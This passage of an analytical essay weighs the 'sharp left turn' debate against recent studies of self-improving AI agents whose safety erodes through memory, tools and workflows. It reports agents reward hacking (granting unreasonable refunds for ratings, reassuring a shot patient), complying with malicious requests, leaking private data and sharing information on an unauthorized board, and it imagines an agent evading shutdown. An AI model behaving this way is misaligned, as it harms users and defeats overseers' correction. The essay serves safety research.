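Symbolic descent would keep whichever program best explained the data. That would correct false beliefs but not a bad goal, unless the data also described what people want and the system used that description to choose its goal. The robot's knowledge of the cloth, for instance, would improve under either goal.

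Chollet's picture of AGI even partly supports Soares. If a program of 10,000 lines could master any field once it had enough knowledge, general intelligence would have the sort of simple core that Yudkowsky expects. The program could be far easier to inspect than a network, but it could also be very capable of pursuing whatever goal someone gave it. According to Summify, Chollet's company hopes to remove humans from the cycle of continuous improvement. People would then have fewer chances to notice that the program's goal was wrong as it gained new options.

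Symbolic gains needn't be gradual, either. When Trinh and colleagues added algebraic rules to their geometry engine, the number of problems it solved rose from 7 to 14 without any training. A result from one narrow field is little evidence about the chance of a sudden jump in general ability, but it shows that a better algorithm can improve a system in one step, with no saved versions in between for developers to examine.

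### Can people read half a million lines?

Readability is the main advantage of symbolic systems, but it declines quickly as they grow. If a careful reviewer can read 200 lines of code an hour, Chollet's hypothetical 10,000 lines would take 50 hours. The 500,000 lines that Marcus attributes to Claude Code would take 2,500 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. An AI could rewrite large parts of a program before a person had finished reading it.

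Reading every line might still not reveal the program's aim. The robot has one line that states its goal, but thousands of rules can influence what a large agent does. Twenty independent yes-or-no choices allow more than a million combinations. A rule that skips slow tests and another that reports success when no test has failed might each look sensible, but together they could make the agent report that broken software works. Marcus praises Claude Code for its symbolic parts but calls the code in those parts "a mess".

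Another difficulty is that a program written by an AI may contain only part of the AI's reasoning. ARC Prize could work out what many of Astra's shorthand notes meant, but Astra's best score also relied on hidden reasoning that ARC Prize couldn't see. A person who reads an agent's notes and code may therefore not learn why it chose one program over another.

Automatic proofs could make up for some of this. A program can come with a formal proof that it has a certain property, and a checker can verify the proof however long it is and whoever wrote it. People then have to understand the property and trust the checker, but they don't have to read the whole program. Hubert and colleagues mention CompCert, a verified compiler (a program that translates code for a computer to run), as an achievement of this kind. Such projects have typically taken a lot of expert work, which systems like AlphaProof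 could reduce.

The hard part then becomes stating the property correctly. When a model translated problems written in ordinary language into Lean for AlphaProof, some of the translations didn't match the originals. This did no harm in training, because AlphaProof could still practise on a mistranslated problem. But a mistranslation in a safety guarantee would matter a great deal. Lean could verify that every plan the cleaning robot makes will end with no heaps in view of the camera, and the floor could still be covered in dirt.

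## Does alignment carry over when ability is gained outside gradient training?

Soares expects trained restraints to fail once an AI gains abilities outside training. He doesn't dispute that capability and alignment are closely coupled in today's methods, but he sees no reason for them to stay coupled through a sharp left turn. He describes slopes that an intelligence can "snowball down", gaining abilities but not alignment.

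Pope expects most alignment methods to carry over with some ordinary engineering. In his 2023 post on evolution, he lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent capability advances, and he doesn't expect catastrophic interference between any technique and any advance. If developers switched to RETRO, a network design that looks up stored text as it runs, he thinks they would probably have to find new settings for training on human feedback and monitor another part of the system, but could do both without inventing new techniques. He adds that the researchers behind these advances weren't even trying to keep older alignment methods working.

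His main exception is interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, because its tools depend on how the network is built. He also sees more risk in AI systems that keep refining their own training data, since a model gets its values mostly from data and repeated refinement could shift them away from human values.

Mowshowitz replied that these techniques had all worked on systems of similar capability, while the hypothesis is about what happens when capability grows. He still counted their success as some evidence for Pope's view, because failure would have been bad news.

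Pope also proposed pairing a capability advance from one list with an alignment technique from the other, applying the advance, and measuring whether the alignment technique becomes less effective. His lists give 8 × 11 = 88 pairs, and nobody appears to have worked through them. But since 2025 several groups have run similar experiments. They take a model with ordinary safety training, let it improve through memory, tools or a better workflow, and then repeat the safety tests.

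### Harmless practice, harmful requests

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let seven models practise on ordinary web and household tasks. The agents stored short lessons from this work and looked up relevant ones later, while their weights stayed fixed. The agents then received harmful requests. The attack success rate is the share of these that an agent carried out.

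Practice raised the rate for every model on all three benchmarks, by an average of about 12 points on one web test, 3 on another and 8 on household tasks. Zhao and colleagues tested whether longer prompts caused the increase by replacing the lessons with equally long but uninformative additions to the instructions. The table shows the results on the first web test, from a version in which the agents kept adding lessons as they worked.

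| Model | Before practice | With lessons from practice | With longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The content of the lessons therefore caused most of the loss in safety, even though every lesson came from a harmless task. Zhao and colleagues think this happened because the lessons explain how to get things done but never when to refuse. For example, a note on how to light a stove could also help someone who asks how to start a dangerous fire. The agents became less safe when they looked up more lessons at a time.

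This looks like a small version of Soares's slope, since the agents gained know-how without being taught what to use it for. It also fits a simpler rule Pope relies on, that showing a model an action makes similar actions more likely. If that is all that happened, developers can respond by adding examples of refusal. When Zhao and colleagues tried this, the agents carried out fewer harmful requests but also refused more harmless ones.

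Some of the increase may not be a loss of alignment at all. The attack success rate combines willingness and skill:

attack success rate = share of harmful requests attempted × share of attempts that succeed

Suppose an agent attempts 40% of harmful requests and succeeds at half of those, so it completes 20% overall. If its notes raise its success rate to three quarters, it completes 30%, even though it is no more willing to attempt them. Zhao and colleagues found such cases when they read through the failures. Among GPT-4o's newly unsafe household runs, 26.5% were unsafe mainly because the lessons had corrected the format of its output. For Claude, the share was 38.9%. On the web test, the share was at most 17.4% for any model, so improved skill explains only part of the decline in safety.

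### How a service agent learned to give refunds

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied agents that change themselves through their memory, tools, workflow or weights. They call it "misevolution" when these changes have unintended harmful results.

Shao and colleagues found the largest drop in refusals when an agent used memories of its earlier work. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds on real software problems and summarized the strategies that had worked. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code. With the summaries in its context, it refused 54.4%, and its attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Shao and colleagues then told the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself. Its refusal rate rose to 66.9%, which reversed a little over a quarter of the drop.

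A second experiment tested for in-context reward hacking, in which a model uses its context to find a shortcut that earns a good score but defeats the purpose of the task. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each contained a history of actions and the ratings they had earned, followed by a new request. In one case, a medical agent had earned good ratings for reassuring replies, and it told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. None of the seven models behaved unsafely without the histories, but with them the models did so in 71.8% of cases on average, or 51.4% after the reminder to decide independently. Because the researchers wrote the histories themselves, these rates show that models often take such a shortcut when the history points to it, but not how often an agent would come across one.

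They also let an agent build up its own history over 100 simulated customer conversations and tested it after every ten. Its behaviour was stable for roughly the first 50 conversations and then deteriorated abruptly. The logs showed that it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings.

This is the closest any of these experiments comes to the sudden failure Soares describes. A single event changed the agent's behaviour without any weight update that developers could have inspected. But the agent hadn't become much more capable, and the ratings were a poor measure of service quality from the start. The experiment was also a single simulation, with ten test questions at each check. A developer who read the notes might have spotted the problem at once, because the agent had written down its mistaken rule.

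### Tools and workflows

Shao and colleagues tested agents that make their own tools by giving eight models pairs of similar tasks. For example, an agent might write a tool to unpack an archive and later reuse it on an archive that could contain a malicious file path. On average, the second task went wrong in 65.5% of cases, either because the tool was insecure or because the agent used it carelessly. There is no matching figure for agents that write fresh code each time, so the result shows bad security habits but not necessarily that reusing tools made them worse.

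Agents were even worse at vetting other people's code. When asked to turn projects with hidden malicious code into tools, the best of six models refused only 7.28% of them. It refused 69.0% when the researchers told it to assess each project's safety first. The model could already recognize much of the danger, but nothing had prompted it to check. Pope's ordinary engineering can reduce this kind of failure, though 31% of the malicious projects still got through.

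In the workflow experiment, a search procedure spent 20 rounds improving how an agent built on Qwen2.5-72B solved programming problems. The winning workflow made three separate attempts and chose the best. The share of malicious requests the agent refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

Nothing about the model had changed, and simple arithmetic can account for most of the fall. If each attempt has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the last step prefers any answer to a refusal, the system refuses only when all three attempts do:

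0.363 × 0.363 × 0.363 = 0.048, or 4.8%

Real attempts at the same request aren't independent, so the close match is partly luck. But a restraint that works only some of the time gets weaker whenever a scaffold makes several attempts and keeps the most complete answer, and developers who test only the model would miss this. Adding an instruction to consider safety when choosing an answer raised refusals to only 13.1%.

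### Private information in the wrong place

Safety can also appear to decline over time because the agent's tasks become more sensitive. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email agent on 1,867 messages from an Enron employee's mailbox, from the period before the company collapsed. Violations accumulated even when the agent had no memory.

To separate the two causes, Al-Tawaha and colleagues saved copies of an agent's memory after different amounts of use and put the same questions to each copy. They counted an unsafe answer as a violation only if the agent answered safely without memory and they could trace the unsafe content to something in memory. Across eight memory designs, violations tended to rise as the memory grew. The order of the messages mattered much less than how much the agent had stored.

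Many of these violations look like confusion rather than a change in the agent's goals. In one example, the agent's memory held two employees' severance payments, £15,000 and £25,000, and it promised £20,000 to a third employee who asked what to expect. In another, an agent in a medical practice used one diabetic patient's records to answer another diabetic patient's question. The counting rule also excludes cases where memory turned an unsafe answer into a safe one, so it measures the harm memory does, not its net effect on safety.

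An agent's memories of a user's personality can affect decisions to which they are irrelevant. For example, an agent that remembers its user as thrifty might choose the cheapest setting where quality matters most. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong et al., 2026) tested eight models in 105 professional scenarios. Agents with personality memories chose worse tool settings in 38% to 83% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 5% to 12% for agents with neutral memories. The researchers had refined the scenarios to provoke the problem, so everyday rates are probably lower.

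*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to Pope's test because it measured usefulness and safety in the same agents. The study used a simulated personal assistant with access to its user's email, finances and health records. In each of 48 task sequences, one copy of the agent could rewrite its instructions, memory procedures or tools, and a paired copy could not. The self-improving copies of Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna completed more of the later tasks in all but one comparison, but they also committed safety violations that their counterparts avoided.

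Das and colleagues searched for sequences in which useful updates to an agent would cause later safety violations. They kept only safety tests that the agent passed before the updates, then revised the tasks to find ones it would fail afterwards. The results therefore show that such violations can happen, but don't measure how often. They also found that a monitor reading the agents' reasoning could prevent unsafe behaviour with few false alarms.

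Knowledge outside the weights can also spread between agents. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents under test had shared information on an unauthorized message board.

Losing text from the context can be as harmful as adding it. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of research on long-running agents, links goal drift to context compaction, which replaces earlier text with a summary, because the summary can silently omit part of that text. If the omitted part is "ask before you spend money", the agent loses a restraint that was in its context but not in its weights.

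### Does changing the weights do less damage?

These results would support Soares's emphasis on gains from outside training only if similar gains from gradient training did less harm, which the evidence so far doesn't show. Shao and colleagues also tested models that had trained themselves with gradient updates, including one system that invents coding problems, solves them and learns from the solutions. Safety declined in every model they tested, even though the self-made data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Another self-trained agent refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before training, but did neither afterward.

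Fine-tuning by people can also weaken a model's alignment. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on insecure code starts to misbehave in unrelated areas. Shao and colleagues stress that researchers chose those examples for their flaws, whereas their own agents went wrong without anyone selecting flawed data. But Das and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened a model's safety training.

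Both routes can erode safety, but nobody has measured which erodes it more for the same gain in ability. The existing studies use different models, tasks and tests. A fair comparison would take one model and one set of solved problems, fine-tune one copy on the solutions, and give another copy the same solutions as notes. Suppose both copies improve from 40% to 60% on new problems, while refusals of harmful requests fall from 95% to 85% in the fine-tuned copy and to 70% in the copy with notes. For each percentage point of improvement, the refusal rate would have fallen by 0.5 points in the fine-tuned copy and 1.25 points in the other. A similar difference across many models would show that the route matters. Equal losses would suggest that safety erodes because the system learns from examples of tasks done without hesitation, whether those examples are in its training data or its notes.

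The damage already seems easier to repair when it comes from an agent's notes, which developers can delete, than when it comes from retrained weights and nobody saved the old ones. When Shao and colleagues gave a self-trained model extra safety training, its rate of safe answers rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before self-training.

But gradient training also allows a protection that notes don't. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) describes models that improve through repeated training. With no safeguard, their abilities rose steadily and their safety collapsed. Penalizing unsafe outputs slowed both the collapse and the gains. A third method located the parts of the network that produce refusals, then penalized any training step that changed how those parts behaved. Safety stayed above 95%, and the models gained as much ability as they did without a safeguard.

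This supports Pope's forecast, although the method relies on interpretability, the approach he thought least likely to carry over. The method is also the kind of correction Soares expects to fail, because it can't stop an agent from writing a bad note.

Developers can instead control what goes into the notes. *SafeEvolve* (2026) presents a system that turns records of an agent's unsafe behaviour into small changes to its safety instructions and skills. The system keeps every version, so people can audit and reverse changes. The agents reportedly became safer without becoming less capable. But the system also trains the model with gradient updates to use the new instructions, so we can't tell from this result how well scaffold edits would work alone.

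### Which techniques have to survive the turn?

Some alignment techniques may not need to keep working through a sharp left turn. In the plan that Krakovna and colleagues considered most promising, developers would use their techniques before the turn to find a model with good goals, and the model would then protect those goals as its abilities grew. Interpretability tools could stop working during the turn without ruining this plan, because developers would already have used them to find the model.

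The model needs to acquire good goals before it understands that it is an AI in training, because a model that understands this while it has bad goals has a reason to hide them. Developers would therefore look for undesirable goals or early signs of deception and start again if they found any.

Once the turn begins, the plan depends on the model's goals. A model with the goal of helping people has a reason to keep that goal, since a later version with other goals would help them less. It might be able to foresee such changes before it is good at planning in general. Krakovna and colleagues compare this to people who are otherwise poor planners but know that a trip to Las Vegas might turn them into gamblers. But the model might miss a subtle change in its goals or fail to foresee where a new way of thinking would lead. The plan fails if the model can reflect on its goals only once it has gained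 all its other abilities.

A commenter thought this missed the main danger, which was that the model could keep exactly the same goals and still stop doing what people want, because those goals had matched people's wishes only while its options were limited. Krakovna replied that a model with a strong enough aim of being helpful would ask for feedback when it faced an unfamiliar situation. That is plausible, but it requires developers to get the aim right before the turn, which Soares doubts they can do. Most of the difficulty would then come earlier, while people can still run tests.

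Today's agents show little of the vigilance that the plan requires. The coding agent in Shao and colleagues' experiment wrote the summaries that weakened its own refusals. But nobody had asked it to watch for this, so the experiment didn't test the plan. Researchers could test it by asking an agent to predict, before saving a note, how the note will change its answers to a fixed set of harmful requests. An agent that predicted accurately and rejected the notes that would make it less safe would be protecting its restraints in a modest way.

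### From today's agents to much more capable ones

None of these experiments can confirm the sharp left turn, because the agents gained too little. They learned strategies for fixing software or a better way to combine three answers, which doesn't amount to mastering new sciences. The forum post *Sharp Left Turn: a more important problem* argues that the hypothesis is about specific dynamics that break alignment as capabilities grow, though people often reduce it to the observation that capabilities generalize more than alignment. The failures in these experiments had different causes from the ones Soares describes. Zhao and colleagues' agents copied a habit of getting things done, and the office assistants mixed up their files. The results don't show any agent working out that a restraint blocked a goal and then removing it.

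Good results at this level wouldn't refute the hypothesis either, since Soares predicts that alignment will look fine before the turn. They can test Pope's more immediate claim that ordinary engineering will keep up, and the evidence so far is mixed. In every case where Shao and colleagues tried simple instructions, they recovered some but not all of the lost safety. Protecting the refusal circuits worked much better, but only for gains that come through training.

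A trend across models would be more informative than any single result. Pope's forecast would look better if stronger models lost less safety for the same gain in ability, and if a fix developed on one model kept working on its successors. There is no clear trend yet. On the 40 cases with misleading ratings, GPT-5 had the lowest rate of unsafe behaviour, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, another of the strongest models tested, had the highest. In Zhao and colleagues' first web test, the success rate of attacks on Claude rose by 6 percentage points and on GPT-4o by 13, but each was an increase of about 35% over the model's starting rate.

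One kind of failure would support Soares's view more than additional privacy leaks would. Suppose an agent accepts shutdown throughout its training and for months of use. It then teaches itself enough about computer networks to avoid shutdown, and does so although nothing in its notes recommends it. If its reasoning showed that it did this to finish a task, and an agent given the same knowledge through training didn't avoid shutdown, that would be evidence that the restraint failed for the reason Soares gives and that how the agent gained the knowledge made a difference.
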